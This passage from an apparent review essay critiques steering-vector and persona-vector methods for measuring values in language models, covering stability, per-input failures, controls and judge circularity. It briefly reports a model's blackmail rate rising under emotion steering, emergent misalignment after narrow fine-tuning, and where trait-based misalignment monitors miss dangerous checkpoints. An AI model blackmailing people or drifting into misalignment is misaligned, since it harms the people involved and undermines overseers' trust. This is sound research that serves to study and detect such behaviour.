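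Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values have a different structure from human values. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that GPT-4o's graph predicts these models badly. Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible, but not which values cause changes in others, so the arrows in the graph had to come from GPT-4o. Several of the 17 values, such as social cynicism and breadth of interest, aren't among Schwartz's values. A fairer comparison would give people the same questionnaire and run the same algorithm on their answers. The resulting graph might differ from GPT-4o's as much as the models' graphs do.

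## Are steering vectors as sensitive to their examples as word axes are to their anchors?

A steering vector that averages the differences between contrast pairs is calculated the same way as an affluence axis, so it could depend just as much on who chose the examples. A reliable steering vector should change little with new examples and affect different inputs similarly. Steering vectors usually change little when researchers draw new examples from the same collection, but their effects vary widely between inputs.

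### How many examples a stable vector needs

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, measured how quickly a steering vector stabilises as the number of examples grows. It used 36 collections of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as accepting changes to one's goals. For each behaviour, Braun averaged the differences from 500 contrast pairs in Llama 2 7B Chat to get a reference vector. He then computed vectors from smaller random samples of the same pairs, drawing 25 samples at each size. For most behaviours, vectors from 100 pairs had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference, and vectors from 150 pairs were above 0.95.

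These figures somewhat overstate stability, because the smaller sets consist of pairs that also went into the reference. The formula for the expected agreement between two lists of anchor pairs gives a rough correction. If a behaviour just reaches 0.95 at 150 pairs, and its differences all have the same length, the average cosine between those differences must be about 0.04. Two vectors from separate sets of 150 pairs would then have a cosine of about 0.86, and two from separate sets of 250 pairs about 0.91. It takes about 200 such contrast pairs to match the stability of 40 anchor pairs like those on the soft-hard list, but contrast pairs are easy to generate.

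*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar check for a more elaborate steering method in Gemma 2 2B. Vectors from two random draws of examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the effect on the model's behaviour hardly changed.

Both checks redraw examples from one collection, which is like picking different anchor pairs from the same thesaurus. Agreement can be much lower when the examples come from a different collection, as it was for Reblitz-Richardson's moral directions.

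### The same questions in another format

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, presented the same questions to the model in seven formats. The formats were different combinations of attaching the answer to the question, adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and adding five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour from two different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on the pair.

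Some of this arises because the researchers record the hidden state at different tokens. They use the answer itself when it is attached, and otherwise the token just before it. But even among the four formats with an attached answer, the cosines went as low as 0.25.

On average, vectors from the different formats nevertheless steered about equally well, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy with the others. The agreement was much weaker for individual questions. Vectors from the format with only worked examples tended to succeed on questions where several of the other vectors did badly. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore work on different inputs.

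*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also found that similar directions and similar effects need not go together. Its vectors were meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector built from one set of test questions also worked on another set, although it had a low cosine similarity with that set's own vector. This is weak evidence, because the two vectors came from different layers, and a low cosine similarity between layers means little. In Qwen3.5 9B, vectors from different sets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering had no effect.

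### Averages and principal components

Researchers who use the same examples in the same format can still get different vectors if they combine the pair differences differently. The mean keeps what the differences have in common, while the first principal component is the direction in which they vary most. Im and Li point out that if every difference were identical, the mean would equal that difference, but there would be no first principal component because nothing would vary.

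The mean of the differences and their first principal component can be perpendicular, as an invented example shows. Suppose showing a trait adds 1 to the first coordinate of a hidden state, and ending on the letter A instead of B adds 2 to the second. The answer that shows the trait is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, so half of the differences are (1, 2) and half are (1, -2). Their mean is (1, 0), which is the direction of the trait. Their first principal component is (0, 1), which separates A from B and is unrelated to the trait.

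Something like this may explain the poor results for principal components in Im and Li's tests. These are the percentages of questions on which the steered model chose the answer that shows the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Mean difference | First principal component of the differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to its goals | 90 | 68 | 82 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 |
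| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 |

When Im and Li plotted the hidden states for the first of these behaviours, positive and negative examples differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found instead that the choice of method hardly affected the output. They built a mean-difference vector and a principal-component vector from the same 50 pairs, for five traits in two models. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from -0.54 to 0.32, but the texts they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on each trait. They conclude that researchers can't use steering results to identify one direction as the model's own. They also give a mathematical reason: if a change to the hidden state doesn't affect the output,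 adding it to a steering vector doesn't change the results.

The mathematical argument is reasonable for small changes, but the experiment adds less support than it seems to. It compares the two steered texts with each other, so the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect. For sentiment in the Llama model, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and still gave similar texts, which is easier to explain if both vectors were weak than if both were effective.

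### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much steering effects vary between individual inputs. They tested 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and measured the log odds of the answer that shows the behaviour against the answer that doesn't. If steering towards the behaviour lowers the log odds from 1.0 to 0.6, it has had the opposite of its intended effect, even though the model still prefers the answer that shows the behaviour. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the inputs. Earlier studies had mostly looked at averages, which hide the variation between inputs.

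Braun and colleagues found the same problem on 36 datasets, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 other questions to test it. All seven formats had a positive average effect, but steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 29 to 43 per cent of the test questions, depending on the format. This share varied much more between behaviours, from 3 to 50 per cent. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average shift was between 2.1 and 3.2 in log odds, enough to raise a probability of 50 per cent to at least 89 per cent. For the six least steerable, answers to about half of the questions shifted the wrong way, and some formats had a negative average effect.

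These percentages count a tiny shift the same as a large one. A vector that only shifted answers slightly and at random would score 50 per cent, so a high percentage can mean that the vector has little effect rather than a harmful one. But for some behaviours, Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of inputs, one shifting the right way and the other the wrong way, which random shifts would not produce. Both models are also small and old by now, so the rates may differ in current chatbots.

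The format of the answers explains part of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B showed the behaviour, so the letters should have cancelled out of the vector, as in the example above. Even so, models responded to the vector differently for each letter, which balanced examples can't prevent. The vector for accepting changes to one's goals worked better when the matching answer was B, and the one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Models were also generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". These differences explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

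Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer without the instruction were mostly easy to steer with it (a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), though the average effect was smaller. Vectors transferred slightly better when the model's unsteered answers were similar in the two settings. This is a limitation because people often want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

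### Parallel differences

Researchers can compute PairDir for contrast pairs as well as anchor pairs. Braun and colleagues found that when a behaviour's pair differences had a higher average cosine with one another, steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way. Similarly, a word axis with a high PairDir tends to be more accurate.

Braun's thesis also compares the length of the differences with the length of the steering vector, which is short if the differences cancel out. The average difference was about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, a ratio of two would mean that the average cosine among them was 0.25 and that a typical difference lay 60 degrees from the steering vector. A ratio of four would mean an average cosine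 of about 0.06 and an angle of about 75 degrees.

More examples make the steering vector more repeatable, but they don't bring the individual differences any closer to the vector. Each difference is the shift that would turn the hidden state for one answer into the hidden state for the other. Even if these differences had an average cosine of only 0.06 with one another, two vectors from separate sets of 250 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.94. A researcher can therefore estimate the average shift precisely and still have a vector that is wrong for most questions.

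Parallel differences correlate with successful steering across behaviours, but the evidence comes from one model and one kind of question. The correlation also doesn't hold when the format changes. When Braun put the same encouraging instruction before every positive prompt and the same discouraging one before every negative prompt, without attaching the answers, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 to the reference for most behaviours, but these vectors steered no better. All the differences contain the effect of the same two instructions, so they are bound to be nearly parallel, just as soft-hard and softer-harder are. However, the test questions used the plain format with no instruction, which may have put these vectors at a disadvantage.

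It isn't clear whether a behaviour is hard to steer because of the model or because of the examples. Tan and colleagues found that largely the same datasets were steerable in both of their models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The thesis concludes that the problem lies mainly in how models represent the behaviour, so better examples can't solve it. But each behaviour had only one collection of questions, and Braun changed their format but didn't try a different collection. A badly written set of questions about wealth seeking would produce the same results as a model with no clear direction for it.

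*Genesis Steering* (2026) gives some evidence that the choice of examples affects how well a vector steers. It ranked examples by how likely the model was to have seen them in training, and built vectors from 128 highly ranked examples at each pole. In Tülu 3 8B, these steered better than vectors from random sets of the same size. For excessive refusal, however, every vector scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

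### Topic and length

Unlike anchor words, contrast pairs are whole texts, so they can also differ in topic, length, style and formatting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested how an unbalanced mix of topics affects a vector. For ten concepts, it compared a set of examples with a natural mix of topics to a set of the same size with about 90 per cent of its examples from one group of topics. Each vector was the average for the target concept minus the average for all the concepts.

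With the unbalanced examples, the vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46 per cent, from 0.565 to 0.306. The score combines how well the text expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how well it reads. When the researchers subtracted the topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, so the topic accounts for the whole loss. Few researchers would knowingly use examples this unbalanced, but a collection of texts about benevolence could easily be mostly about charity.

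As with PairDir, the average cosine among differences would not give a warning here, because a shared topic makes the differences *more* parallel.

Xenos and colleagues propose a method that keeps only the part of a vector that lies in directions where examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. The method uses no information about topics, yet it lost only 12 per cent of its score with the unbalanced examples. It also steered better than the plain difference in means in all 12 combinations of model and task. However, it could be risky for values because, like whitening, it may remove overlap that is part of the values themselves.

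### Several concepts in one vector

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, split a steering vector into components. They started with answers to biomedical questions and answers to general instructions, whose difference in means should be a "medical" vector. They matched each hidden state from the medical answers with the most similar one from the general answers, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 features on the differences. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, they ended up with four components: cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

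When Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model with the whole medical vector, the concept it added depended on the prompt. It could be immune signalling in one answer and mouse experiments in another. They had a language model name the concept that steering had added to each of 128 answers, and measured how similar the names were. The average similarity was 0.21 for the whole vector and 0.33 for the four components. Part of this increase comes from selection, because they had kept only components with a clear effect. Selecting from the raw differences in the same way also made the results more consistent, though usually by less.

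A vector built from unsafe and safe answers even contained a component that worked against the rest, by treating requests as illegal or unethical.

A mixture can be accurate, since medicine includes both treatment and research. But when a vector averages over examples, each component's weight depends on how many examples contain it. Two studies could build different "benevolence" vectors because one has more texts about charities and the other more about families. Each vector might still be very stable when its own researchers redraw their examples.

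### Readable but not steerable

A concept that a probe can detect in the hidden states may still be impossible to steer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested Gemma 2 2B on simple completions such as "Paris is the capital of". A linear probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

Billa's explanation is that a direction must be aligned with the words the model can produce. To measure this, Billa applies the model's final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer and counts how often the correct next word comes out on top. This distinguishes three situations:

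- If even a flexible, nonlinear probe can't find the answer, no steering method should work at that layer.
- If the nonlinear probe finds it but the output step doesn't, a difference in means should fail, though more complex methods might succeed.
- If the output step finds it, a difference in means should work.

Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, a concept's best score on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well it could be steered, in each of five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score close to zero on both. Without them, it was still at least 0.84 in three models but only about 0.5 in the other two. The measure failed for gender, which scored well but barely responded to steering. Billa suggests this is because "she" was already likely, at about 40 per cent, but that left plenty of room for an increase.

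A trained probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. For example, it can learn that prompts ending in "Wednesday" go with "Thursday" before the model has computed the answer. Braun's thesis has a related problem, because it tested a linear classifier on the same 1,000 hidden states used to train it. The classifier separated positive from negative examples well, but in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

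Billa's measure may not carry over to values, because it covers facts with one-word answers. Steering halfway through the model had no effect on these facts. But Tan et al. and Braun et al. strongly shifted some behaviours by steering Llama 2 at layer 13 of 32, and Billa's own test with refusal also worked at a middle layer.

### What to report about the examples

A study of values should publish its contrast pairs, or at least report how many there are, who or what wrote each side, and how the two sides were matched. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) does this for five personality traits, with 200 sentence pairs per trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. The study should also report the layer, the token at which it recorded the hidden states, and how it combined the differences, since each can change the vector.

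The average cosine among the pair differences takes almost no extra work to compute, and a low average suggests that a single vector is unlikely to steer the behaviour well. Researchers can also split the pairs in half and compare the resulting vectors. If halves of 125 pairs each give vectors with a cosine of 0.80, two separate sets of 250 should give about 0.89. A comparison with pairs that someone else wrote is more informative, because both halves of one collection share its author's habits. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their main result with new items, and a study that does this can also report the cosine between the old and new vectors for each value.

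If the study steers the model, it should test the steering on new questions. It should report how many inputs moved the wrong way, and by how much, separately for each value and answer format, because a good average over 20 values could include one for which half the inputs moved the wrong way.

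## Does it count as evidence that a direction changes or predicts behaviour?

Much of the early research on bias in word vectors assumed that making the vectors less biased would also make software built on them less biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* and found no reliable link between bias measured in the vectors and bias in the software.

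They studied two kinds of software. One works out whom a pronoun refers to, and might link "she" to a nurse more readily than to a farmer. The other detects hate speech in tweets, and might do this better when the target is a man. They used English and Spanish text, and vectors from word2vec and from fastText, a related program that also learns from fragments of words. Each experiment had four steps:

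1. Train word vectors and compute their WEAT score, for example for how much more closely careers are associated with men than with women.
2. Build the software on these vectors and measure how much its accuracy differs between groups.
3. Make the vectors more or less biased, either by removing up to 5 per cent of the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart in the finished vectors.
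4. Measure again, and correlate the WEAT scores with the accuracy gaps.

The 32 combinations of software, vectors and measures covered hundreds of trained models. For pronouns, word2vec gave a moderate positive correlation, but fastText gave none. Pronouns were the easiest case, because the WEAT lists and the test sentences both use words about careers. English hate speech detection showed no overall relation, and no Spanish combination had a positive correlation. The choice of program could also reverse the bias. With fastText, tweets the English detector flagged as hateful were correctly flagged more often when aimed at men than when aimed at women, by 10 percentage points. With word2vec, trained on the same tweets, they were correctly flagged less often when aimed at men, by 4 points.

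Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, argue that the WEAT lists and the software tests mostly measured different biases, which may explain part of the failure. When they took the words for the bias score from the software's test data, they found moderate to high correlations for some tests, but little or none for others. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in texts, which is how sociologists use such scores.

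### The case for steering

Steering seems to solve this problem because it tests a direction on the model itself. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also changed their vectors, but they retrained the software after each change, so it could learn to use other information in the vectors. Steering changes only the model's hidden states, without retraining it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore describes steering as a causality test for probes. If adding a direction consistently changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the corresponding representation influences the behaviour.

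The test can expose directions that only look plausible. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied a model that describes images. They built steering vectors from the average hidden states for two classes of image. When they steered the model towards "pizza" as it described a picture of hay bales on a farm, it described a picnic. Vectors built from the class names instead of images worked no better than random ones.

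A successful steering experiment shows that adding the vector changes the output, but not that the model normally uses this direction or that the label correctly describes what changed.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

A probe can detect a concept through something that merely accompanies it. A direction can therefore predict a model's behaviour without influencing it, just as a barometer can predict rain without causing it.

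*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering in two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. Linear probes and differences in means detected concepts equally well. With either method, a text that contained the concept scored higher than one that didn't about 94 per cent of the time. For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. Steering with differences in means scored 0.24 on average, and steering with probes only 0.10.

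Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89. Since even the better directions steered poorly, a failure to steer is weak evidence that a direction is meaningless. The concepts came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and many were about particular words, so the scores may differ for values. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also disputes AxBench's low ranking of sparse autoencoders.

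Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each method separately. A direction can look better in such a comparison because it tolerates a stronger push. Sadeghi and Becker instead compared their directions at the same side effect. They measured how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$K = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

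Here $p(t)$ is the probability of the next token $t$ without steering, $q(t)$ is its probability with steering, and the result is averaged over the sentences. If two tokens are equally likely without steering, $K$ is 0.02 when steering changes their probabilities to 60% and 40%, and 0.22 when it changes them to 80% and 20%.

Their series of directions follows the formula

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

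where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma$ describes how much the hidden states vary within each group of texts, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ controls how much this variation counts. In the earlier invented example, the difference in means was (1, 1) and the variances were 9 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives the probe direction, (1/9, 1). With $\lambda = 1$ it gives (1/10, 1/2), and with $\lambda = 100$ a direction very close to (1, 1).

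In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment ranked a text with the property above one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the plain difference in means. But when side effects were equal, the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. An intermediate direction was 27 to 56 per cent stronger, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they built and tested the directions on the same kind of text.

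If a study measures a value with a probe but steers the model with a difference in means, it has tested two directions, so the steering result doesn't validate the probe's scores.

### Vectors that can't write their own name

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) used mathematics, where definitions settle how concepts are related, to test steering as a way of validating concept vectors. Gangloff built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts and 48 emotions from texts about each one. Projections onto the mathematical vectors separated texts about a concept from other texts moderately well, but steering with these vectors hardly changed what the models wrote.

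In one comparison, Gangloff inserted a single sentence about a concept into a text without naming the concept. The text's score on the concept's vector rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and a language model used as a judge detected that the text was more about the concept. Steering raised the score by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected no such change. Steering also worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and above that range the text became incoherent.

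To explain this, Gangloff distinguishes a concept's *reading vector*, built from texts about it, from its *writing vector*, the direction that most increases the probability of its name. For emotions, the average cosine between the two was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one. For mathematical concepts it was typically 0.01 to 0.02, so steering with the reading vector barely raised the probability of the name. After steering the larger model, the name of an emotion typically ranked 20th to 40th among all possible next tokens, while the name of a technical mathematical concept ranked below 16,000th. Across 48 mathematical concepts, names ranked better when the cosine was higher.

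How well steering works therefore depends partly on whether the vector points towards words that express the concept. This could make value vectors look better than they are. A benevolence vector that mainly makes "kind" and "caring" more likely would produce text that a judge rates as benevolent, even if it didn't change the model's decisions. However, Gangloff didn't test value vectors, and the emotion vectors that pointed towards their names may have changed more than word choice. According to Gangloff, Sofroniew and colleagues used emotion vectors in a 2026 study to raise a model's rate of blackmail in one scenario from 22 to 72 per cent.

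Gangloff recommends checking vectors against known relations between concepts, as Abootorabi and colleagues did with the Schwartz value circle. The vectors for mathematical concepts reflected how closely two concepts are related, but so did simple word counts from the same texts. The vectors also did not show which of two concepts includes the other, as "group" includes "abelian group". The same comparison with word counts could show how far shared vocabulary explains the similarities between value vectors.

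### Truthfulness or contradiction?

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show how a vector can produce the intended result for the wrong reason. They tested vectors meant to make models stick to the facts instead of agreeing with the user. Each of the 64 facts in the test had two prompts, one in which the user asserted a wrong answer and one in which the user asserted the correct one. A vector for truthfulness should help when the user is wrong without doing harm when the user is right.

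The team tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four combinations, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score of the correct answer when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model contradict the user. If the team had tested only cases where the user was wrong, steering would have appeared to work in all four combinations.

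The results were different when human raters judged answers that the models wrote freely. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had seemed to contradict users under both scoring methods, steering raised the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 when the user was right. In Qwen3 14B, which had passed under one scoring method, the gains were 2 and 0 points, respectively. Even with mirrored prompts, the conclusion depended on how the researchers measured the outcome.

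A vector can also strengthen whichever answer the model already prefers. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in a small Gemma model, a vector built to favour correct answers did so on questions where the correct answer was already more likely, but favoured the wrong answer where that was more likely. If the model could already answer most of the test questions, the vector would have looked like a truthfulness vector. A study of benevolence should therefore include enough questions on which the unsteered model prefers the less benevolent answer, and report the results on those questions separately.

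### What to compare a steering vector with

Adding a large vector in any direction disturbs a model, so researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. This control is easy to pass because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the directions the researcher cares about, so the model may hardly respond to it. A fairer comparison scales the random vectors until they affect the model's output on unrelated text as much as the steering vector does.

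Luo and colleagues compared a truthfulness vector in Qwen3 14B with 320 random directions. On average, the random directions had 26.5 per cent of the vector's effect, possibly because the model initially favoured the user's answer, so any disturbance weakened that preference and looked like a gain in truthfulness. The vector's direction did matter, since no random direction matched its effect and reversing the vector reversed the effect. But directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the vector had 73 per cent of its effect. Beating random directions therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the one direction for truthfulness.

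Another control keeps the contrast pairs but randomly swaps the positive and negative text in about half of them. The swaps should remove the concept and preserve everything else about the examples. This control can fail when the pair differences are nearly parallel. If all the differences were identical, swapping some of them would only shorten or reverse their total, and scaling the result back to full strength would give either the original vector or its opposite. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of their shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors, all with cosines above 0.8, had a larger effect than the real vector, which made it narrowly fail the team's strict significance test. Researchers who use shuffled pairs should report these cosines, because a good vector may seem to fail when the control still contains the concept.

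Vectors built for other purposes can be a harder control than random ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards a task using a vector built for it. In Llama, the vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random direction 0.18, but three structured comparison directions reached 0.61 to 0.67. With only the random control, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task.

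Some steering vectors also pass strict controls. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying that they don't know. This raised the share of abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on questions that the models had been answering wrongly and inconsistently. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and survival instinct, in four models. The vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average. The average shift was close to zero for random directions of equal length, random directions with matched side effects, and vectors from shuffled pairs. These averages combine steering towards a behaviour with steering away from it, so a general drift like the one Luo and colleagues found would largely cancel out. Reporting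 the two separately would make the control stricter.

### Outcomes that shouldn't change

Raj also tested whether the vectors damaged abilities they weren't meant to affect. For each vector, Raj chose the setting with the strongest effect that kept losses on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then checked that setting on new questions. Only 9 of 24 settings chosen under the 1-point limit still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 40 of 55 under the 3-point limit.

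Even these limits protected only the abilities that Raj had used to set them. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which Raj had not used to set it, fell by 10 percentage points on average. The mathematics test had 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings, but the average loss is large enough to matter. A study of values should measure abilities as well as values other than the one it steers. Cosines between vectors can't replace these measurements, because across 1,176 tests in which Raj steered one behaviour and measured another, the cosine between the two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect.

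Steering in both directions is another simple check. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol rate freely written answers on a scale from 0 to 4, without knowing how the model had been steered:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose and fell as intended. Hallucination increased whichever way Raj steered, which is what general disruption of the model would produce. A test that steered only towards hallucination would have appeared to succeed.

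### How to make a persona vector

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, turned the difference in means into a general recipe for measuring character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The recipe starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used a close variant for altruism in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters:

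1. Describe altruistic answers, for example as ones that emphasise helping others at a cost to oneself.
2. Have a language model write 50 moral dilemmas.
3. Put each dilemma to the model with five instructions that encourage altruism and five that discourage it.
4. Have another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Keep the pairs in which the encouraged answer scores at least 50 and the discouraged one less than 50.
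5. Average the hidden states over each answer, and take the difference in means.

The recipe requires a model that will write answers on both sides of a trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in two open models. They couldn't build an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil answers, but they recovered one from a version of the model with further training. So auditors may find it hardest to build vectors for the traits that matter most.

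### Who scores the outcome?

Studies of persona vectors usually have a language model score the steered answers for the trait. These scores aren't independent of the vector if the same judge, using the same description of the trait, also selected the answers used to build it. If the trait is altruism, anything the judge mistakes for altruism will then influence both the vector and the test.

Sun and Zhang's games offer a more independent outcome, because the model has to divide money or choose whether to cooperate. In the simplest game, it receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give away. Steering towards altruism raised the average gift from 15 dollars to as much as 55, so the vector changed decisions as well as words. In another game, the model had cost the other player 100 dollars and could offer compensation. Steering tripled the judge's altruism ratings in that game but raised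 the amount offered by only half.

For forgiveness, ratings and choices moved in opposite directions in several games. After the other player betrayed it, a strongly steered model wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around 30 dollars. The judge rated such answers as highly forgiving, although the choices were less forgiving than without steering. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that using GPT-4.1-mini both to select the examples and to rate the results may be circular. A second judge given the same description could also mistake forgiving language for forgiveness.

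A psychologist who didn't know Zeng and colleagues' results marked which of 17 traits are desirable in a clinician. For 16 of them, the psychologist's opinion matched the models' default behaviour, which showed the desirable traits strongly and the undesirable ones weakly. This is reassuring about how the models behave, but it is little evidence about the vectors, because default behaviour involves no steering.

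Scores on persona vectors can also fail to track the behaviour their labels suggest. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) projected models' advice onto several trait directions. The impolite direction ranked contemptuous answers above others 98 per cent of the time, but the reversed sycophancy direction ranked answers that clearly pushed back against the user above other answers just 57 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

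### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also used their persona vectors to predict how fine-tuning, or further training, would change a model's personality. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. For instance, models trained to write insecure code or give bad medical advice may also recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors both predicted and controlled such changes in personality.

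The prediction uses the average hidden state on a fixed set of prompts, before and after training:

$$\Delta s = (\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}) \cdot d$$

Here $d$ is the trait direction from the original model, and a large positive $\Delta s$ means training has moved the model towards the trait.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an outcome that doesn't come from the trait description. The team fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved copies (checkpoints) during training. GPT-4o scored each checkpoint's answers to an established set of questions about misalignment. The team called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its usable answers were misaligned. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers again, all 36 test runs kept the same label.

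The team compared an "evil" vector, made in the style of Chen and colleagues, with a set of seven directions that included honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each model, they fitted a formula from the projections to the misalignment rate on four training datasets, and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others:

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | Dangerous ranked above safe |
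|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 98.9% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 93.9% |
| Size of the change in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 95.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 76.3% |

The evil vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but raised many false alarms. The size of the change in the hidden states, regardless of direction, ranked the checkpoints slightly better. Nghiem and colleagues gave that measure a small advantage by reporting whichever version missed the fewest test checkpoints. Even so, the evil vector's ranking score of 93.9 per cent isn't good evidence that it specifically measures evil, because more training tends to produce both a larger change and more misalignment.

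The seven directions passed stricter controls. The monitor missed 37 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality and humour, and 44 per cent when it used seven random directions. The team also trained the models on dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The safe training moved Llama 72 per cent as far as the dangerous training, but the monitor gave false alarms for less than 1 per cent of the safe checkpoints across the four models.

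This success came from the seven directions and the fitted formula together, so it doesn't show that each direction measures the trait it is named after. The rankings of the traits by importance were almost unrelated across models, and Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating the directions as separate measures of honesty or harmlessness. The monitor also gave little advance warning. It raised the alarm before misalignment crossed the threshold in four of 24 dangerous runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

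The relation between a persona vector and misalignment can also depend on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training a small set of added weights on insecure code moved a model with 32 billion parameters towards the misaligned persona, but training all the model's weights on the same data didn't. A forecast that works for the first method could therefore fail for the second.

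The paper also reports that removing the persona direction from a model's hidden states reduced misalignment, as expected if the direction contributes to it. But steering a model away from the persona *during* training raised misalignment from about 24 to 51 per cent, while steering with a random direction of the same length lowered it. Training probably compensates for the steering by moving the model's weights further towards the persona.

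## Does an axis show what a model values, or only what it knows about values?

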